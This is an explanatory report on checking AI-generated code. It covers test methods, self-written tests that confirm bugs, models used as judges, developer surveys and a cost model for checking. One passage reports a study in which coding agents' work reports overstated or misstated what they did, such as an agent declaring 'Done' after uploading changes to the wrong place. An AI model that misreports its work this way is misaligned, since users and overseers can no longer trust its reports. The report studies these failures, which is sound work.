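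The most common approach was to try different prompts by hand with some goal in mind, and the next most common was to check informally without a plan. Fewer teams wrote test cases in advance, and fewer still used automated tests. Some teams checked the structure of a reply instead of its exact content, and added retries or fallback code for replies in the wrong format. Many faults were in the ordinary code around the model, such as code that couldn't parse a reply. Students found it hard to decide whether a reply was wrong or merely unexpected.

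One student described changing the team's prompt many times until the results were "consistent and correct". This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate, because trying many prompts on a few examples makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck. The team would need to test the final prompt on new examples to find out how well it works.

The researchers acknowledge that the participants were students on a single course and that professional teams may work differently. The reports were also part of the students' assessment, which may have encouraged them to make their testing sound more orderly than it was. The study describes what the teams did but doesn't show which methods caught the most mistakes.

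### The deterministic envelope

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) proposes letting a model's work vary freely inside a "deterministic envelope" and controlling only the result. Before the run, the team records the software's starting version, the prompt and the model's settings, and decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions it must meet. The agent then works on a separate copy. Its result becomes the official version only if it passes the exit check, and the team keeps a record of the run and the decision.

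Their example is an agent that adds validation of international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment service. The code must reject invalid numbers with a particular error code, pass all existing tests and use only approved libraries, among other conditions. The agent can't change the acceptance tests. In three imagined runs, the agent writes different code each time. The exit check accepts two versions because they meet every condition, and rejects the third because it uses an unapproved library, even though that version might work.

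How much freedom to give the model depends on how easily the team can check the result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Plenty of freedom, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance with sampling or later review |
| Irreversible | Little freedom, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no model call in the live process |

The company can undo an entry in a draft ledger, so it could accept the invoice reader's total automatically if the total matches the line items. Paying the supplier is harder to undo and should require a stricter check first.

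Mandl and colleagues describe the proposal as conceptual and have not tested it on real projects. Nobody yet knows whether teams that use it produce more reliable software, or how much extra work it takes to define the conditions and keep the records. If a second model performs the exit check, its verdicts may vary too, and the paper leaves open when such a check would be reliable enough.

The proposal also depends on the team thinking of every property that matters, and the paper offers no general method for finding them. In the IBAN example, the requirement doesn't mention lowercase letters, so one version of the code could accept an account number typed in lowercase, another could reject it, and both would pass the exit check.

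## Ways of checking, and what each can miss

The shop's prompt didn't specify what order the emails should be in, and one run returned the alphabetical function, `sorted(set(emails))`, which the shop can't use. The table shows what nine kinds of check would reveal about this function and roughly how much effort each takes for code this short.

| Check | Cost | Does it reveal the wrong order? |
|---|---|---|
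| Reading the code | A minute of attention | Yes, if the reader knows that order matters |
| Compiling and type checking | Seconds | No |
| Running it | A minute | Only if somebody looks at the order of the output |
| Example tests | Minutes to write, seconds to rerun | Yes with Bob, Ann, Bob; no with Ann, Bob, Ann |
| Property-based tests | Perhaps half an hour to write | Only if one of the rules concerns order |
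| Comparing two implementations | A second implementation | Yes, if the other one keeps sign-up order |
| Static security analysis | Minutes of computer time | No |
| Looking up a source | Minutes | No, though it can confirm that a set loses the order |
| Formal proof | Hours or days | Only if the specification mentions order |

Most of these checks find the mistake only if somebody has already thought about order.

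### Reading, type checking and running

Reading the code can reveal problems on inputs that nobody has tried, as well as clumsy code that works. But a reader who hasn't thought about order may see `sorted` and take it for a harmless addition. The problem with `list(set(emails))` is harder to spot, because the reader has to know that Python sets don't preserve order. Reading also takes longer as the code grows, and the reader's attention may lapse.

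A type checker confirms that the parts of a program use compatible types. If the programmer declares that the function returns a list, the checker will reject `return set(emails)`. It accepts both of the shop's functions because both return lists, even though one list is in alphabetical order.

Another run might have returned `emails.unique()`. Python's lists have no such method, so the program would stop with an error. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented methods like this one do little harm because they fail as soon as the code runs, and a coding agent will often correct the error. He considers mistakes that produce no error, such as the alphabetical function, more dangerous.

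Code that uses a method or package the model invented usually fails at once, but an invented method in a branch that handles empty lists won't cause an error until the program receives an empty list. An invented package may also install without an error if an attacker has registered its name.

Willison insists that programmers try the code themselves, since neither review nor automated tests can prove it right. Trying it by hand doesn't prove that it works on other inputs either, but programmers might notice something they hadn't thought to test. For example, when running it on the real customer list, they might see that the first twenty addresses all begin with A.

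### Example tests and property-based tests

An example test that checks whether the input Bob, Ann, Bob produces Bob, Ann catches the function that returns names in alphabetical order. The programmer can rerun the test after every change with almost no effort, but it covers only the inputs somebody chose. It wouldn't show what happens when a customer signs up twice, once in capitals.

The order of `list(set(emails))` can change between runs, so the function may pass this test on one run and fail it on the next. Programmers call such a test flaky. If the shop needs the emails in sign-up order, the occasional failure points to a real fault in the function. Otherwise, the function is fine and the test shouldn't check the order. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test suites of four database systems. Of the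 115 flaky tests they inspected, 72 relied on an order that wasn't guaranteed.

Passing a project's existing tests may be weak evidence that new code works. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with models' versions and reran the projects' tests. They read 212 of the changes by hand and found several kinds of faulty patch, including some in which the model had changed nothing. Tests written for the old behaviour can easily pass when a requested change is missing.

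A test can pass because its checks never ran. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study of models as code reviewers and found that the study's tests for one set of Python problems defined their checks without calling them. Every program that loaded had passed, including 252 buggy ones, all of which failed once Farrag called the checks. Programmers can guard against this by confirming that a new test fails on code they know is wrong.

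In property-based testing, the programmer writes rules that must hold for every input, and a tool such as Hypothesis generates many inputs in search of one that breaks them. For the shop, two rules are that no address appears twice in the output and that the output contains exactly the addresses in the input. The alphabetical function satisfies both. A third rule, that addresses stay in the order in which they first appeared, would expose the error within a few tries. The generated lists also include cases that people forget, such as an empty list. Writing rules takes more thought than writing examples, and a mistaken rule makes correct code fail.

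*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much the effectiveness of tests depends on what the test writer knows. Like the shop's prompt, the requests used in the study left out a detail. One was for a function that keeps a number between two limits, but it didn't specify what should happen if the lower limit was above the upper one. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight such requests, and a hidden test suite showed that 30 were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under different instructions.

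| What the test-writing model received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The request and an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| The request and the full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

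The comparison favours the specification, because the hidden suite enforced rules that only the specification stated in full. But the shop is in the same position, since a test author who hasn't been told about sign-up order can only guess at it.

Guessing also causes false alarms. Two of 15 sets of property-based tests rejected a correct program for reading Roman numerals because they treated "IIII" as invalid, a rule that wasn't in the specification. On three trickier tasks, the tests from the edge-case instruction failed correct code in 33% of checks, while those based on the specification never did. Haeri and Ghelichi found no faults in 45 programs for eight further tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm. At least in small functions, omissions in the request now seem to cause more trouble than the algorithm.

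A specification helps catch faults only in the behavior it covers. Deleting the rules about invalid input from the specification reduced the number of faulty programs caught from 30 to 6. Even a complete specification can lead to a poor test. One rule required a size of at least 1, and the model tested it with 0, which the program rejected. The test therefore missed a fault that appeared only at −1.

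### Comparing, scanning, looking up and proving

Programmers who compare two implementations on the same inputs don't have to work out the right output in advance, which is often the hardest part of testing. The method works best when one implementation is obviously right, even if it is slow, such as a loop that removes duplicate addresses by adding each one to a new list unless it is already there. It misses any mistake that both implementations share.

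In 82 cases in Farrag's study, a model rejected a program labelled correct and proposed a fix that behaved differently from the original on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of the cases. It supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64 and the original's in only 2. When the comparison showed a difference, the program that had passed the tests was usually wrong.

Static security analysis looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. GitHub's CodeQL builds a database that records how data moves through a program, then queries it for particular weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) includes a function written by Gemini that takes an image name from a web request and opens the file with that name. CodeQL flagged it because a visitor could request `../../etc/passwd` and receive a system file.

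Neither of the shop's functions contains anything of this kind, so both pass. A scan takes little human effort until it raises an alarm, which somebody has to assess. It can only find what its queries describe. Morkonda and colleagues studied twelve types of weakness, and CodeQL's queries found no instance of six of them, including three that had no query.

A programmer can check a factual answer by looking up the source. If the model states that `dict.fromkeys` keeps the original order, running the code isn't conclusive, because the installed version might keep the order without guaranteeing it. Python's documentation guarantees it from version 3.7 onwards. Ordinary software can confirm that a cited page exists, but a person usually has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim and applies to the version in use.

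A formal proof covers every possible input. The programmer states what the program must do in a language such as Dafny, F\* or Verus, and a separate tool checks a proof that the program does it. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note that proofs have historically required a lot from programmers, and propose that models write the code and the proof together. The programmer doesn't need to trust the model's proof, because the tool checks it.

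The programmer does need to trust the specification. "No address appears twice" holds even for a function that always returns an empty list. Adding "every address in the input appears in the output" rules that function out but still allows the one that sorts the addresses alphabetically. If a model writes the specification from the shop's prompt, it may again omit the order requirement, and the proof will still succeed.

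### Tests that share the code's mistake

A check is independent if its mistakes don't come from the same source as the answer's mistakes. If the programmer asks the model to test the alphabetical function it has just written, the model may well choose Bob, Ann, Bob as an input and give Ann, Bob as the expected output. The test then passes only because it shares the code's assumption that repeated names should be dropped.

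*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence. Someone then has to check whether the tests express what the user wanted, which replaces one kind of reviewing with another. The paper still recommends tests that record a requirement once, so that people don't have to check it repeatedly.

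In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept the hardest fault to detect for each task. Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation that contained the faulty code and in a new one with only the task description. The tests caught about 14% of the faults in the original conversation and 25% in the new one. The gap ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across the five models.

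Tests based on both the description and the code caught only about 2 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to double-check its tests didn't close the gap with tests based on the description alone. When asked to double-check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, but they caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Tests that followed the code and tests from the description both executed about 97% of the lines, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

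The expected outputs seem to be the main problem. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the other tests did, but reported it more often. *Coding Triangle* (2025) also suggests this. Models' programs scored up to 40% higher on tests they had written themselves than on the official ones. When the models supplied only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models given buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug (3.84%) than exposed it (2.98%).

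The 25% figure is low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect. The same model wrote the code and the tests in both arrangements, so the experiment measures the harm of showing it the faulty code, not the benefit of using a different author. A new conversation doesn't remove a misreading that the model makes every time, as GPT-5 did with "colleagues" in Cunha and Macedo's study. For the shop, the surest remedy is to have a person write down one expected output.

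### A second model as judge

A second model can review code in seconds, and current models are good at spotting bugs. Farrag asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to judge about a thousand short Python and Java programs against written requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 16.0%.

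Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. The original study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), used older models, and its rates averaged 42% and 61%. Under the original study's scoring, Farrag's reviewers made about a third as many false rejections as those older models.

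The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how common bugs are. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer that explains and fixes would flag nearly all 10, along with about 5 of the 90 correct ones. If only 1 of every 100 is buggy, it would raise about six false alarms for each bug it catches.

The corrected figures probably overstate the reviewers' accuracy. Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that at least one reviewer had rejected, so if all six missed a defect, their acceptances would still count as correct. The reviewers' fixes also need testing. They passed the tests 93% of the time when the reviewer had rightly rejected the program, but 29% failed the tests or didn't run when the program had no known defect.

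A second model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. The effect may be smaller when a model reviews code, because it can work from the requirement and the program, but if both models misread the requirement in the same way, the review would still miss the error.

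Asking a model to reread its own code without running tests is a weaker check. When Haeri and Ghelichi tried this with their smallest model, it broke three correct functions and repaired none.

For the shop, the most useful thing even a perfect judge could do is point out that the prompt doesn't mention order.

### Reports, explanations and stated confidence

A coding agent usually finishes with a report of what it changed and tested, which may be all the programmer reads. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' own records. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more.

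The team also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and the tests had passed. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next try.

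Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with a false claim, and recorded agent activity averaged nearly 13 minutes, with a median under 6. These cases come from users who noticed a problem, so they don't show the effects of false claims that nobody notices.

A model can check a report fairly well if it also has the record of the work behind it. Given both, GPT-6 Astra found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them. A detector built on the same model, with guidance on the common kinds of false claim, found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

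Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The model might explain that it sorted the addresses "for a clean, consistent result", which makes the alphabetical order look like a considered choice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested this with 125 high-school graduates in five groups. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems meant to be too hard for them to solve alone. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

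| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides were best at judging wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 such judgements, so a seven-point difference could be chance. The clearer finding is that none of these aids helped much, since even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given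 50%. A programmer can do better by running the code.

Models' stated confidence has been a poor guide too. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (June 2026), Siddiq, Rahman and Santos had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks designed to invite security flaws. They then asked each model how likely its code was to be secure. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted their attacks.

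Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 38.3% of all the programs were insecure even though the model had put the chance that they were secure at 80% or more. Another table in the paper gives lower figures for the same tasks, from 9.0% to 16.9%. In the higher set of figures, GPT-4o-mini's was 33.9%. Only about 14% of its programs were secure, so at least 70% of those it rated so highly must have been insecure. On 125 tasks in larger, real projects, between 70% and 83% of the models' outputs were insecure but rated highly. Changing the temperature barely changed how far the models' stated confidence exceeded their results.

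These models are small or old, and the tasks were chosen to cause problems, so the rates don't carry over to current models on ordinary work. Some of the overconfidence came from code that didn't work. When Siddiq and colleagues discarded the programs that failed their functional tests, between 46% and 86% of the total, the average gap between confidence and results shrank by 31% to 39%. They recommend running functional tests before asking a model about security, and using its stated confidence only to decide which code a person should review first.

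## How much developers trust and check in practice

Nearly half of developers trust AI output when they can easily verify it, according to the latest annual survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers. The results, published in October, include 14,304 answers to a question about how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
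|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow changed its question about trust after 2025, so its report of "a huge increase from 31% last year" compares answers to two different questions. The new figure, just over 87%, combines all the answers that express some trust. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the *accuracy* of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 33% of respondents that year trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, and 46% distrusted it.

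A developer who somewhat distrusts AI code and therefore tests all of it would have been among the 46% in 2025. In 2026 the same developer could truthfully choose "when I can easily verify the output" and join the 87% without any change of mind. Trust may well have grown, since the models have improved, but the two figures can't show by how much. Favourable opinions of AI tools, which Stack Overflow asks about separately, rose only from 60% to 62%.

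The most popular answer is also ambiguous. Some people who chose it may check every output and rely on those that pass, which is verify before trust. Others may rely on output without checking it, as long as a mistake would be easy to find. The respondents also don't represent all developers, because they chose to take part in a survey that, as Our World in Data points out, is open to anyone.

### Not fully, and not always

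Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked more directly about checking in an October 2025 survey of over 1,100 professional developers. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. These are the figures that LeadDev cited.

Both questions set a strict threshold. Many careful developers would not fully trust a colleague's code either. The 48% who always check excludes developers who check 19 changes out of 20 or skip the check only on throwaway prototypes. Prototypes are the most common use of AI in the survey, reported by 88% of developers, but 58% also use it for business-critical or mission-critical services.

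Some press coverage dropped these qualifiers. BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* states that 96% of developers do not trust the code to be correct, and ITPro reports that fewer than half review it before committing. These versions imply that developers distrust the code and mostly ship it without reading it, which goes well beyond what the developers told Sonar.

Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in the gap between trust and checking. It also reports that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code. Companies that buy a checking tool may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool prevented outages.

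The two surveys' findings are closer than their headlines suggest. About 93% of Stack Overflow's respondents chose an answer that limited their trust in some way, close to Sonar's 96%. Almost everyone surveyed has reservations about AI output, but the surveys don't show how they act on those reservations.

*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, which sets out a study's plan before the main work begins. The team intends to interview between 20 and 50 software professionals, partly through laddering, in which the interviewer keeps asking why. If someone avoids using AI to review AI code, for example, the interviewer asks why that matters, then why that reason matters, until the answers reach a basic goal or value. The team has collected 163 survey responses in Finland but has not reported findings from them.

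### Mostly, people run the code

Researchers who program have given the most detailed accounts of how they check an answer. In a 2025 survey reported in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked respondents to describe one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. They received 527 accounts and could classify 506. Nearly all respondents were from the United States, most were at universities, and ChatGPT was the most common tool.

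| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
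| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked another AI tool | 0.4% |

These are minimum figures, because people may have made checks they didn't mention. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of automated tests. Even so, the 2.8% is low compared with the 28.7% of the same people who said they regularly used unit tests in their work. Some of them may see no point in writing a test for a script they will run once.

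How much a successful run proves depends on the task. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see whether the lines are thicker, and 56 of the 100 people who described a plotting task checked by looking at the plot. The shop programmer's task of removing duplicates from a list counts as data handling, where a result can look fine and still be wrong. Of the 121 people with data-handling tasks, 26 reported only running the code, a check that the alphabetical e-mail function would have passed.

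Others took more care. One respondent made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on them, much like testing the e-mail function with Bob, Ann, Bob. Another fitted a statistical model to a small dataset whose result they already knew.

One person usually read the code only after seeing that it worked, and concluded, "I am frequently running untested code". Whether this counts as "trust but verify" depends on what the code does when it runs. A faulty script that draws a graph does no harm, but one that overwrites the original measurements may do permanent damage before anyone reads it.

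Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for running code over reading it in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* They gave 76 people, most of them recruited in university courses, 25 minutes for a programming task in Python or Java. The participants then watched recordings of their screens, divided them into intervals, and labelled what they had been doing and why. Among the 62 who used AI, the share of intervals spent reading was about 15 percentage points lower than among the 14 who didn't, and the share spent running code was about 10 points higher.

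The team assigned people to groups based on their existing AI use, and those who rarely or never used AI worked without it. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or working style as well as in their tools. Those without AI also completed fewer steps, so they may have had less code to run.

Wu and colleagues describe a "trust but verify" sequence in the recordings of people who used AI. These people first tried to understand the context, then implemented code, and only then planned or designed new code, which reverses the usual advice to design first. Despite its name, the sequence doesn't include verifying code or evaluating suggestions, for which participants had separate labels.

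"Verify before trust" fits the follow-up interviews with 14 participants better. One participant described trying the assistant's suggestion, keeping it if it worked, and otherwise changing it or asking for another. If the trial does no harm, this person is checking the code before relying on it.

Running the code often wasn't enough to ensure that it was correct. Of the 62 people who used AI, 32 completed every step of their task, but only 10 got every step right. Wu and colleagues had chosen tasks with clearly visible results so that people could see whether their code worked. The gap suggests that many accepted results they hadn't checked closely, though some may have known about their mistakes and run out of time to fix them.

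### Feeling careful and being careful

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to compare how carefully reviewers said they read code with where they looked. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files averaging 77 lines. Some passages carried a prompt and a label saying that an AI tool had generated them, but people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they read it came from what they believed about its author.

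Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for simple passages and largest for the most complex, a 25-line passage where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the label made no clear difference to the length of their saccades, the jumps the eye makes between resting points. Shorter jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading rather than skimming.

Many participants said in interviews that they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on it but did not read it more thoroughly. That conclusion relies heavily on the length of eye movements as a measure of thoroughness. A reviewer whose eyes move through the code as usual, but who stops longer to think about a line, may be reviewing it more carefully. The files contained deliberate faults, but the team did not measure how many each reviewer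 found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time improved the reviews.

Some participants also checked more than their answers suggested. Twenty of the 32 said that the label hadn't changed their approach, and one decided early on that "it's all code", but even they tended to give the labelled passages or their prompts a quick extra look. Trust didn't reliably shorten reviews either. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code still spent longer on the labelled files, looking more for poor style than for faulty logic.

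O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Their confidence was not clearly related to which of the common checks they reported, or how many, which is another reason to doubt people's sense of their own care. Confidence was higher among people who were more confident in the tool (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect) and among those more confident that they could do the task alone (0.30).

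One possible explanation is that some people feel sure of their evaluation partly because they already trust the tool. Another is that a short written account doesn't record what someone checked in enough detail. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which is right. Either way, a developer's statement that they checked the code carefully is weak evidence of how well they checked it. It would help more to know which inputs they tried and what results they expected.

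### Six months of use

Habits may also change as people gain experience with the tools. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 158 professional engineers who used AI assistants answered a questionnaire in October 2024, and 101 answered another in April 2025, with 95 completing both. Respondents rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more).

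By the second questionnaire, 82% said they spent less time writing code. To see how the balance of work had changed, Vella and Blincoe took the average rating for reviewing, testing and debugging and subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant shift towards verification.

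But the engineers were not necessarily doing more checking than they had without AI. Their average rating for the three verification tasks rose from 2.77 to 2.92, which is just below "about the same". Checking had become a larger part of their work mainly because the rest had shrunk. The ratings may understate how much checking they did, since people who read a suggestion before accepting it may not think of that as reviewing or testing.

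One engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, while another was now spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. Either change could be sensible if it matched how well the tools had performed on that engineer's work, but the study didn't measure how often the tools were right.

Of those who answered both times, 82% had switched to a different combination of assistants, so a change in their habits could be due to better tools as well as to experience. The study also included only people still using AI, so it left out anyone who had lost trust and stopped.

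### Novices and experienced developers

Beginners don't seem to trust AI code blindly. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 24 of 61 students somewhat trusted generated code to work, 24 distrusted it, 13 were neutral, and none trusted it highly. High trust was also rare among experienced developers. TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* reports that 2.5% of them trusted AI output highly in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, compared with 3% of all respondents.

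In O'Brien and colleagues' study, neither the most common kinds of check nor the number of checks varied clearly with respondents' programming experience, which ranged up to 50 years with a median of six. But two people who report the same check may do it very differently. An experienced scientist who inspects a table may know which value is impossible, while a beginner may only notice that the table isn't empty.

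Experience did affect people's confidence in themselves, though their confidence in the tool was about the same at every level. Those with less than about four years of programming tended to be more confident in the tool's ability to do the task than in their own, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners may use AI for work they couldn't do alone, while experienced programmers use it to save time on work they could. If so, beginners rely on the model most for work they are least able to check.

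Sonar's results fit this pattern. According to BetaNews, 66% of the less experienced developers said that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable. 40% said that it takes more effort to review than human code, slightly more than the 38% of all developers in the survey who said so.

Some beginners know the danger and still don't check much. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) cites research in which students typically asked for a feature, copied in the code, tested it and reported any errors to the model, without thinking much about whether the code was right. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), seven of 14 students trusted ChatGPT and seven didn't. Two who trusted it explained that they could check its suggestions with Dafny's built-in verifier. Another was tired, got code quickly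 and "strongly trusted" it.

Familiarity with the task may matter more than years of programming. Wu and colleagues found that people accepted suggestions most readily when they knew a task very well or hardly at all. They were more sceptical when the task was one they recognised but weren't fluent in, such as connecting to a database. People who know a task well can often judge a suggestion at a glance, while those who don't know it at all may accept one just as quickly because they have nothing to compare it with.

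One participant who trusted ChatGPT completely assumed that their own prompt was to blame for any wrong output. Another got code that failed and spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken. People who attribute errors to their prompts or equipment will not learn much about how often the model is wrong.

### Wrong answers or different answers

Developers who check AI code could be reacting to its errors, its variation from run to run, or both. Most of their complaints are about errors. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the top frustration, named by 45% of respondents, was solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", which a deterministic model could also produce.

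In *The Case for Vibe Modeling* (2026), a small study of why people distrust language models, participants considered several ways of building software with a model's help. In two of these, the model drafts or updates the system's design before code is generated. For those two, the reasons for distrust that participants chose most often included invented information, oversimplified problems and convincing but wrong explanations. None of these reasons is about answers varying from run to run.

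Other complaints sound closer to non-determinism but may not be about it. Practitioners in the workshops behind *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) rated trust as the most severe problem in reviewing AI-generated changes, and one of their complaints was inconsistent attention to detail. They gave the example of an agent that used the wrong version of a software library even when the prompt specified the right one, but an agent that made this mistake on every run would draw the same complaint. Similarly, one of Vella and Blincoe's engineers wrote that AI sometimes made them more productive and sometimes wasted their time, which could describe different runs of one prompt or different tasks.

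Most developers probably can't tell from experience whether a model's answers vary from run to run or whether it handles some prompts better than others, because they usually see only one answer to each prompt. A model that succeeds on Monday's request and fails on Tuesday's seems unpredictable, but a deterministic model could produce the same results.

Few people seem to look for variation on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of checks from what respondents wrote, and it has no category for running the same prompt again. Only two of the 506 accounts mentioned asking another AI tool. Wu and colleagues found that people with AI edited their prompts more often than those without it, but an edited prompt asks a new question, so it doesn't show how much answers to the original vary. Khojah and colleagues' reviewers saw only one version of each passage, so the study can't show how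 they would respond to variation.

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments outside everyday programming that showed people several answers at once. Conflicting answers lowered some participants' opinion of the AI, but neither experiment measured how much programmers check code they intend to use.

One of Wu and colleagues' participants searched Google to confirm a link from ChatGPT, which turned out to be correct, and explained, "It's not about whether it's wrong — I just want to be sure." Variation in the model's answers could cause this caution, but Wu and colleagues interpret it as a general preference for a second source.

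Researchers could separate the two causes by giving programmers two assistants with the same error rate, one that always repeats its answer to a given prompt and one that doesn't, and recording how often they check each. None of these studies did this. In the Finnish survey, 103 people answered an open question about whether and why their trust in AI tools had changed. Some may have mentioned answers that vary, but Määttä and colleagues have not yet published the responses.

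## When to check before use and when afterwards

Whether a programmer should check an answer before using it, afterwards or not at all depends mostly on how much harm a delay or a mistake would do. Checking takes about as long before use as afterwards. Checking first delays the work, but if the programmer checks afterwards, a wrong answer may do damage before it is found.

### Three policies and their costs

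Suppose a model's error rate on some kind of task is *p*, and a check finds an error with probability *d*. The check costs *c*, and waiting for it costs *w*. If the programmer uses a wrong answer and finds the error later, the damage and repair cost *R*. If nobody ever finds it, the loss is *L*. The average cost per answer is then

$$\text{No check} = pL$$

$$\text{Check afterwards} = c + p\,(dR + (1-d)L)$$

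$$\text{Check first} = c + w + p(1-d)L$$

A programmer who checks afterwards pays *R* for the errors the check finds and *L* for the ones it misses. A programmer who checks first pays for the wait every time, but only the missed errors do any damage. Both formulas contain *c* and *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, so subtracting one from the other leaves only *w* and *pdR*. Checking first is cheaper when

$$w < pdR$$

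or in other words, when the wait costs less than the damage it prevents on average. *L* doesn't affect this comparison, because the same check misses the same errors whenever the programmer does it. It does affect whether to check at all, since a later check pays for itself only if *c* is less than *pd*(*L* − *R*).

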